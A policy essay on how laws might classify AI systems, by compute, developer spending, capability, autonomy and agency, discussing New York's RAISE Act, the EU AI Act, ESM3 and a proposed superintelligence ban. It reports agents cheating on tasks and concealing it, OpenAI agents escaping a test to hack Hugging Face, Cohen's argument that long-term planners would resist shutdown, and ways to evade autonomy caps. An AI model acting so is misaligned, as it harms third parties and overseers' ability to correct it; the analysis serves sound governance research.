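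The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

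Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These duties therefore cover some unreleased systems that the EU's use-based rules miss.

The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

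Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum for a first violation would be 0.2% of that revenue.

Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois is the third state with such a law, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives its starting date as 2027.

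### Testing what a model can do

Under the AI Act, benchmarks and other technical tests can also show that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

For that decision the Commission uses Annex XIII, a list that combines several of the features this debate is about:

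- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmark results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end users.

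A model trained with modest compute could therefore still enter the top tier, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

New York's law relies on capability thresholds that developers set themselves. It uses compute to determine which large developers must test their models. These developers must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, test for them, and, depending on the results, apply the precautions they have promised.

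Anthropic's thresholds are an example. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the three threats in the company's August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announces new thresholds for the last two. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, since early versions are often vague, but it could also change one because its models are about to cross it. New York's law will require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their frameworks.

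Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can be difficult even with good access. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A legal class based on this threshold would have been open to dispute for the models it was meant to identify.

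A tier based on test results also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding one brings a company under a strict law, the company has an incentive to avoid investigating and disclosing such abilities. The public currently relies on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks. Requiring the tests reduces this problem, but the law then needs another trigger to determine who must run them. Compute works reasonably well as that trigger because developers have to budget for it anyway.

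### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and don't say exactly what duties should follow, which could range from regular public disclosures to inspections like those at nuclear power stations.

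Some writers compare AI companies with banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous when the manufacturer changes how it operates. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company is more like a bank in this respect, because it keeps changing its models after release and may use one model to build or monitor another.

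Some hazards also have little to do with any single model's abilities. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company might own a capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a weaker model that knows a good deal about them. The two together could be more dangerous than either alone, and testing each model separately would not reveal this.

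Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law requiring a full report after every adjustment would be unworkable. Under the proposal, a company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying, and file a separate report before any major step.

A company might try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. Such a split would also be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading firms.

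They find it harder to address the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from small developers. They think the largest companies would still need special rules, but for the rest, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". A spending threshold is a sensible way to find the firms most likely to create a new hazard first, but it works poorly for finding everyone who can reproduce that hazard two years later.

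New York and California combine a model test with a company test, but their company test measures revenue rather than spending, which matters for start-ups. Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion, spends half of it in a year on a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and earns $40 million. The $1 billion spending test would cover it fully. New York's law would impose only the lighter duties, and its main penalty clause would not apply, because that clause covers only large developers.

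### The case for sorting by capability

The first argument for capability tiers is that they don't require legislators to predict how a model will be used. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose agent in advance, which makes use-case tiers difficult to apply. Future models may also make possible kinds of work that don't exist yet, and legislators are not especially likely to foresee them.

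Ability also limits the worst harm a model can do. A model that can't find flaws in software won't break into a power station, whatever its user asks for. Once a model has that ability, it might break in for a criminal, by accident, or while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so it makes sense to require strong security before anyone knows which is most likely. But the limit depends on the whole system, so better tools and more time to think can raise it after the developer has finished testing.

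Some hazards are also hard to deal with at the point of use. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the business that buys it can rarely discover this, let alone correct it. A use-based law would give duties to that business, even though it may be the first to be deceived.

Use-based rules also usually cost more in total, because they apply to far more companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. They contrast this with HB 1709, a use-based Texas bill from 2025 that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm would help decide who saw the advertisement. HB 1709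 was unusually broad, though, and a law with the AI Act's exemptions would exempt more businesses.

### Where compute and ability come apart

Compute is a useful proxy only while models with similar compute have similar abilities. Better training methods weaken that link. If, for illustration, they halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then in four years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today using about 6 × 10²⁴. That is below both California's threshold and the EU's.

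Falling compute prices cause the opposite error. More companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and the law begins to cover models that are far behind the best. Legislators and the European Commission can update the number, but no new number will fix both errors.

Developers can also get around the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. By the formula above, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of such answers takes 9.6 × 10²² operations, about a thousandth of New York's threshold. The New York State Senate's 2025 bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The 2026 text has no such rule, and its method of counting compute does not mention the operations that went into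 the larger model.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model does while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasoned before it replied and did better when it had more time. Other leading developers soon adopted this approach. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company can also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and a law based on each model's training compute would class the group as no more capable than one member.

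Even the compute count is open to argument. It could include or leave out compute used to write artificial training data, on a run that crashes halfway, or on an experiment that improves nothing. If a model keeps learning from its users, training never ends, so it is unclear when to stop counting. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a company near the threshold can use each question left open to arrive at a lower total.

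Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, however, that nobody has devised a technical property that works better than compute as a trigger for regulating models. Errors in classifying models by compute also matter less if it is only a first filter. A developer wrongly included has to run some unnecessary tests, and in the EU the Commission can add a capable general-purpose model that the filter missed. Compute is much harder to defend as the only test, because regulators would then have no way to add the models it missed.

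### The protein model that fits no class

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the EU's filter misses and that the Commission can't easily add. ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to try out thousands of designs on a computer much faster than in a laboratory, which could help them develop vaccines and treatments.

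The same skill could help someone design a toxin or a virus that escapes existing vaccines. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it, and turning it into a weapon. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable expertise. They also cite other researchers who think current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

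ESM3 comes in three sizes. The two larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, are available only through an online service with safety filters. Anyone can download the smallest, with 1.4 billion, so EvolutionaryScale can't control what people do with it.

Under the AI Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, meaning one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 does several tasks, but all of them involve proteins, and the Act doesn't say whether generality within one field is enough. Its recitals can support either answer. Recital 98 suggests that a model counts if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of unlabelled data, which favours including ESM3. Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical examples, which favours excluding it.

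Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, ESM3 is probably not a general-purpose model. As an indication, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They also say that a model built specifically for weather or physical systems is not general-purpose. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not meet the output criterion. The list in Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but it applies only to general-purpose models and so would not cover ESM3.

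ESM3 may fail the compute test too. Qureshi and colleagues say that the smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times the guidelines' figure. But one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take a 1.4-billion-parameter model only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations (6 × parameters × tokens). Reaching the published figure would require about 165 passes with the small model, but between two and three with the 98-billion-parameter version. The figure therefore probably belongs to the largest model. If so, the small model, which anyone can download, used about a fifteenth of the compute in the guidelines' test.

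Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 under Annex XIII, and rewrite its guidelines, which it can do alone because they are not binding. Parliament and the Council could also amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. This would take longer but address the problem more directly, since a narrow model's skill at one thing can make it dangerous.

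New York's law would not cover ESM3 either, because it applies only to models designed for general output. A $1 billion spending test would also miss the model if its developer spent less than that. A use-based law could cover such a model quite easily by adding protein design to its list. The AI Act's list does not include protein design, but sorting by purpose would work better than sorting by scale for narrow models.

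### Context and scale

Critics of capability tiers argue that context matters more than scale. The strongest model may be harmless when it corrects a schoolchild's French, while a simple program can do serious damage if it controls a hospital's drug pumps. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this and write, "There is no such thing as a safe model per se". A widely used assistant with no exceptional abilities can become dangerous if it reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions.

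Supporters of capability tiers can reply that the developer doesn't control most of the context. A bank or a hospital decides what to connect a model to, often long after its release, and a criminal will choose a context that suits them. The developer can at least measure the model's abilities before release, and a hospital that knows those abilities can work out what precautions it needs.

Which side is right depends largely on the harm. For help with biological weapons, ability is the better guide, because an unskilled model is of little use to an attacker in any setting. For unfair hiring, scale is a poor guide, because a larger model may well judge applicants more fairly than a small one, and the harm depends on whether the employer relies on the model's ranking. A law that covers both harms has reason to use both kinds of tier, which is roughly what the EU does.

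### Whether more capable models behave worse

The evidence suggests that a model's capability is fairly separate from its tendency to misbehave. Capability tiers would be more useful if more capable models were also more likely to misbehave, because one measurement would then cover both problems.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied entirely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication,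 but METR says the company removed nothing and changed no conclusions.

If this is correct, the reassurance is temporary. A model with the same tendencies and greater abilities would be more dangerous.

The safety company Gray Swan measures tendencies. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives some of the December 2026 results, as reported by Gray Swan and in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

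| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating clearly does not rise with ability here, since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models and cheated least. This does not show that ability makes models honest. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, so the difference may come from how those companies train their models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives another reason to separate ability from honesty, because contaminating just 1–5% of the training data made models dishonest in other areas.

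METR and Gray Swan can both be right, because a model's ability limits how much damage it can do when it misbehaves, while its tendencies affect how often it misbehaves. Suppose a weak agent cheats in 60% of its runs but can do at most $50 of damage each time, so the average loss is at most $30 a run. If a much stronger agent cheats in only 1% of its runs but does $100,000 of damage each time, the average loss is $1,000 a run. A company that looked only at cheating rates would choose the stronger agent, despite its higher average loss.

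Rare misbehaviour by capable agents is a real danger. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents with the same tendency but less skill would probably have failed to get out.

Cheating rates also vary with the test. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Some models may behave better because they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment. A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a rare situation where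 cheating would bring a very large benefit.

Low-stakes cheating may still be a useful warning of larger problems where the stakes are higher, a view quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August supports this view to some extent, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A regulator therefore has good reason to collect cheating rates alongside ability scores. If it sorted by ability alone, it could put two models in the same class even though one cheats nearly 80 times as often as the other.

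### Whether these triggers would catch a feed

Platforms rarely publish the training compute of their recommenders, so any estimate is rough. Suppose a feed uses 10 billion parameters for each prediction and learns from a trillion views. If each view counts as one token, the formula gives 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The formula is less reliable for recommenders than for language models, because many recommenders keep most of their parameters in huge tables and use only a few entries at a time.

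The total also depends on what counts as one training run. A platform that repeated this training every day would pass 10²⁵ operations in less than six months if a regulator added the runs together.

Even then, the feed would stay out of the top tier. The AI Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and New York's only to models designed for general output, but a feed just ranks posts. Ability tests would not single it out either, since a system that predicts clicks can't write a computer virus. New York's law is also about single disasters, while the harms that researchers have looked for in feeds are small changes in many people.

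A company-based rule comes closer to covering feeds. Meta and Google almost certainly spend more than $1 billion a year on general AI, so the proposal would cover both. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might report dangerous new tendencies in any system it deploys, which, read literally, could include a feed. But they say they are not considering how to regulate narrow systems. A company that ran an equally large feed without developing general AI would also have no duties under the proposal.

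Platforms could also build feeds on top of large language models. The underlying model might then belong in the highest capability tier because of how it could help a hacker or a weapons maker. But its developer could pass every test for those abilities without measuring how the feed's ranking objective affects users.

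## Sorting by autonomy, planning and optimisation

Knowing what a model can do tells us little about what it will do on its own initiative, so some researchers propose classifying systems by how they pursue their goals, for example by how far ahead they plan or how many steps they take before a person checks their work. These proposals come closer to sorting by optimisation power than capability tiers do, though none measures it directly.

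### Agents that broke out of their tests

OpenAI confirmed that two of its models were behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began as a search for test answers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) calls this the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test and attacking another company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, presumably copies of those models. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

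Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that its agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. Common Dreams lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that have acknowledged losing control of their programs.

None of this depended on what the agents were for. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone, and the trouble began before any customer was using them for the task. A use-case tier is little help in classifying an agent whose purpose is to take a test, and the AI Act exempts most testing before release. A capability tier works better, because very few systems have the skill to do this. But a regulator who waited for the test results before classifying the agents would have classified them after the break-in.

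### The case against building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that some agents are too dangerous even to test. They focus on "long-term planning agents", defining such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. Their main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible over a long period.

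In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen set out the assumptions behind the argument, which come from an earlier paper of his:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can.
2. It acts rationally when it is uncertain, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could score highly by interfering with the process that delivers its reward, for instance by taking over the computer that records its score.
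4. Experimenting with that kind of interference is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would succeed in taking control away from people.

If all five hold, Cohen thinks a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control and set its reward to the maximum. After that, it could do better only by reducing the chance that anyone ever interrupts it. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a reason to spend more energy protecting itself. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

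The further ahead an agent plans, the more reason it can have to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent earns one point a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that its owners will switch it off for good. It expects to lose about 0.055 points to being switched off over ten days, and about 368 points over 1,000 days. If disabling the switch took a day's work, and so meant forgoing one point, an agent planning ten days ahead would leave the switch alone, but one planning 1,000 days ahead would have a strong reason to disable it.

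On this argument, testers cannot safely give such an agent a real opportunity to take control, so they have to stage a fake one. An agent that recognises the fake has a strong incentive to behave well until its developer releases it. Cohen says researchers could spend years showing that the fake fools the best agents of the day, and the results would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognises it.

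Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and production controls. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that a planner was safe. He accepts that until then the ban would cover some harmless systems, and says that some long-term planners could in theory be "magnificent".

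He would allow two kinds of system that avoid the incentive. One imitates people, so a very good version should behave much like a person. The other is a reinforcement learner that works in a sealed room and is built to maximise only its reward in the current session, which ends before anyone opens the door. It therefore gains nothing by influencing the world outside. This isolation would make it awkward to use, since it couldn't trade shares or answer customers in real time.

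### How well the argument has held up

The assumption about reward is the easiest to dispute. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits during training without necessarily becoming the system's goal. Cohen concedes that people are a partial counterexample, since many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He thinks the assumption is much more plausible for software that learns by considering different possible sources of reward.

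He also described the chatbots of the time as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that got most of their skill from imitating human text. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act, so the argument applies to more systems than it did when Cohen and colleagues published it.

The July incident supports part of it. The agents went after the answers to their own test, which is close to interfering with whatever determines their score, and they concealed it. But stealing answers to finish one assignment falls far short of seizing power to protect a reward for years, and the published accounts don't suggest that the agents were planning beyond the assignment. The incident also happened during a safety exercise, so tests can still uncover dangerous behaviour in present models, although in this case the behaviour came to light because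 the test failed to contain it.

Gray Swan found that one of the strongest public models cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, which is evidence that good training can make such behaviour much rarer. Cohen could reply that a model clever enough to recognise the tests would also cheat this rarely in them. He may be right, but this makes his argument hard to refute by experiment, because a safe agent and an unsafe one that is waiting until testing ends to misbehave could both behave well in a test.

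The proposal has one clear advantage for regulators: they could apply it before anyone builds the system. An official could examine a training plan and ask how long each task lasts and how far into the future the reward counts. It is less clear what to do about a model that was trained on short tasks but learned to plan over longer periods. The law would also need a cut-off for "sufficiently capable". Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research points out that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of resources used in training, so their planning rule shares the weaknesses of compute thresholds.

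### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. He worries about the same catastrophes as Cohen but wants a criterion that doesn't depend on how developers built the agent.

He considers counting the computation an agent uses while it works, but gives several reasons against it. Researchers know much less about how this computation relates to ability than they do about training computation. Many copies can work on a problem at once, possibly with no information about each other, and each extra copy adds to the chance that one of them will find a dangerous shortcut. An agent can also save the results of one session for use in the next, or retrain itself to do in one step what once took long reasoning, so it is unclear where a session begins and ends.

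Actions are easier to observe. Developers decide which ones an agent can take, and Osogami thinks they can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. What remains is the danger that thousands of individually innocent actions will add up to a disaster. His basic rule deals with this one step at a time:

an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk

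A developer would submit a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would then decide whether to allow deployment. Once deployed, the agent would count its actions and, at the limit, either stop or consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Osogami would count mainly actions with effects outside the agent, such as sending an email, and ignore the individual words the agent generates while thinking.

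The cap limits optimisation power indirectly. An agent that chooses among 20 actions ten times has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences, and each additional step multiplies that by 20. With more sequences, the agent can generally bring about more outcomes, both good and bad. Osogami claims only that the number of dangerous sequences grows, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

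Nobody can test 10 trillion sequences, so a developer would have to rely on a sample. If an agent completes a million runs without a disaster, the developer can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about three in a million per run. For an agent that people use a billion times a year, that still allows up to 3,000 disasters a year. Such evidence is good enough for assessing frequent, minor accidents but much too weak for the rare catastrophes that concern Osogami.

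The assumption that single actions are safe is also doubtful for the agents that companies now sell. A coding agent can write a program and run it, and that one action can do almost anything a computer can do. Osogami answers that an agent with such open-ended actions is "not yet fit for deployment". Applied strictly, this standard would keep most coding agents off the market. He accepts that his approach would slow the spread of autonomy and says this is intentional.

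### Grading agency and autonomy

Other researchers describe agents along several dimensions instead of proposing a single limit. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues identify four features that tend to make a system more of an agent, especially in combination. Suppose a shop tells an AI system to increase its online sales. The system has more of each feature if:

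- the shop specifies the goal but not the method (underspecification);
- the system changes prices and publishes advertisements without anyone checking them (directness of impact);
- its developer trained it to raise a measurable quantity, such as revenue (goal-directedness);
- its decisions build on each other over weeks or months (long-term planning).

Chan and colleagues treat the characteristics they list as matters of degree, so the list helps an assessor ask the right questions but doesn't specify where a stricter class should begin. It fits feeds better than most of the proposals do, because an engagement-ranked feed optimises for a measurable target and acts directly on people, even if it hardly plans at all.

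Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a different set of dimensions: autonomy (how far a system can act without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the range of tasks it can handle. Each dimension has graded levels, and a system's levels together form its profile. A self-driving taxi, for instance, has a large effect on the physical world but handles a narrow range of tasks, while a chatbot with no tools handles a wide range of tasks but has little effect on the physical world. A single overall score would hide that difference.

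*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest of its five levels, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who signs off on important steps. At the highest level, the user is an observer. Autonomy in this sense is a design decision. A company can run the same model as an assistant that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, or as one that pays them while the clerk watches.

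Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This is more practical than asking officials to estimate optimisation power, since an inspector can see where the product requires approval. But the level of autonomy is a poor measure of harm. An agent that reorders a music library while its user only observes is at a higher level than one that drafts changes to a power station's controls for an engineer to approve.

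| Proposal | What it measures | Who measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Whether an algorithm is designed for long-term planning, plus its likely capability | Regulator, using developers' reports | Before development |
| Osogami | Actions in a row without a person | Developer, with a regulator's review; the agent keeps count in use | Before deployment and during use |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness, goal-directedness and planning | Not assigned | Not fixed |
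| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Not assigned | Not fixed |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Developer, with an outside certifier | Before deployment |

### A bill that bans warning signs

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much blunter rule, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that would be able to wipe out humanity, or take away its power, by a plan of its own. Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules.

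Alongside these measures, the bill bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe items on its list of six, which include the ability to:

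- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The ban would apply to developing, possessing or funding such a system as well as deploying it, even inside a company. This avoids the gap the July incident exposed, because the law would apply whether or not there is a sale. The penalties run to 20 years in prison and cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

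Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the list describes AI systems already in use. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR has estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in the research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans automating it and sets no minimum amount.

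The criticism is convincing as a reading of the bill's text. Deception is an even clearer case, because any chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a con man's dialogue has some capacity to deceive. The sponsors might answer that the bill is meant to stop the most advanced systems. Casar says it would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. But the bill's list has no thresholds, so it does not distinguish a model that might escape its developer's control from one that tells a harmless lie.

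In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar propose that the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. That might let a developer keep the rest of a model, although it would be hard to remove a skill as general as deception without damaging others. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

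In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That bill could be more precise than the present one, but it would have to define the term, which the present bill uses once without defining.

Most of the traits on the list are capabilities, so the bill resembles a capability tier with a single, very strict class. It wouldn't measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. It would mostly not cover recommender feeds, unless a court decided that a recommender that retrains itself every night is modifying its own functions.

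### The chess engine and the feed

Strong optimisation is not dangerous by itself. The best chess engines beat every human player, search many moves ahead and pursue a single objective, but they are harmless because they can only choose legal moves. An engine can't bribe its opponent or stop anyone from switching it off, and it has no information about opponents or switches. If a long game counts as a long time, an engine even fits Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planner, and it is exempt from their ban only because it can't take control of anything outside the game.

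A feed can pose a hazard even if it is a weak planner. The recommenders simulated by Carroll and colleagues considered only the next step, so a limit on long plans would not affect them. Osogami's limit on the length of action sequences also suits feeds badly. If each recommendation counts separately, the sequence has a length of one and the limit has no effect. If all recommendations count together, a platform that shows 100 posts a day to each of 100 million users takes 10 billion actions a day, which no sensible limit would allow.

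A regulator therefore has to consider strength together with the scope of a system's actions, how badly its objective fits what people want, and its reach. Adding up scores for these four factors would be a mistake, as the invented scores below, each out of ten, illustrate.

| System | Strength | Scope | Poor fit of objective | Reach | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
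| Engagement-ranked feed | 4 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 400 |
| Office agent in one company | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 168 |

Adding the scores makes the chess engine look nearly as hazardous as the office agent. Multiplying them gives the engine zero, which is more reasonable, because a system that can't affect anything outside its game can't do much harm, however strong it is. The product shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody has a common scale for these features and raising the agent's reach from one to three would put it ahead of the feed.

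The features also depend on each other. "Win the game" is a good objective for a program that can only move pieces, but not for an agent that can also access its opponent's computer. "Pass the test" was a harmless goal for OpenAI's agents as long as they stayed inside the test. Expanding what a system can do may therefore make an adequate objective dangerous, even if the objective and the model stay the same.

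Scope and reach are easier for an inspector to check than strength and fit. A developer can list an agent's permissions and count its users, but the fit of an objective may become clear only after the system has pursued it for some time.

### Ways around a limit on autonomy

An agent can obey Osogami's limit and still do a great deal unsupervised. If the limit is 50 actions and a job takes 1,200, the agent has to stop for approval 23 times. A busy user who spends two seconds clicking "continue" at each stop supervises the whole job for 46 seconds. Feng and colleagues' levels would class her as an approver, although in practice she is closer to an observer. An inspector could look for this by checking how often users reject a step and how long they take to decide.

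Developers can also change what counts as an action. If an agent writes a script that sends 500 emails, the log might record one action or 500. Osogami relies on the regulator to review the definition, and thinks developers will have to spell out the permitted actions anyway to make a useful product. Developers would still have an incentive to define actions broadly so that fewer are counted.

The 1,200-step job could also be split among thirty agents that each take 40 actions, so that none reaches the limit of 50. Osogami addresses this by counting all the linked actions together in what he calls an action graph, which records how one agent's work feeds into another's. The graph for this job has 1,200 actions, far over the limit. The European Commission's draft guidelines similarly treat agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, but an action graph would also cover agents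 whose shared purpose is not on any list.

Cohen and colleagues' rule could face an equivalent problem with time. A developer might train an agent only on one-hour tasks and have it leave notes for its next session. Although no single session would plan far ahead, a series could pursue the same goal for a year. The sealed-room design prevents this only if nothing carried over between sessions lets a later one's success count towards an earlier one's reward, and a regulator would have to inspect the agent's memory as well as its training.

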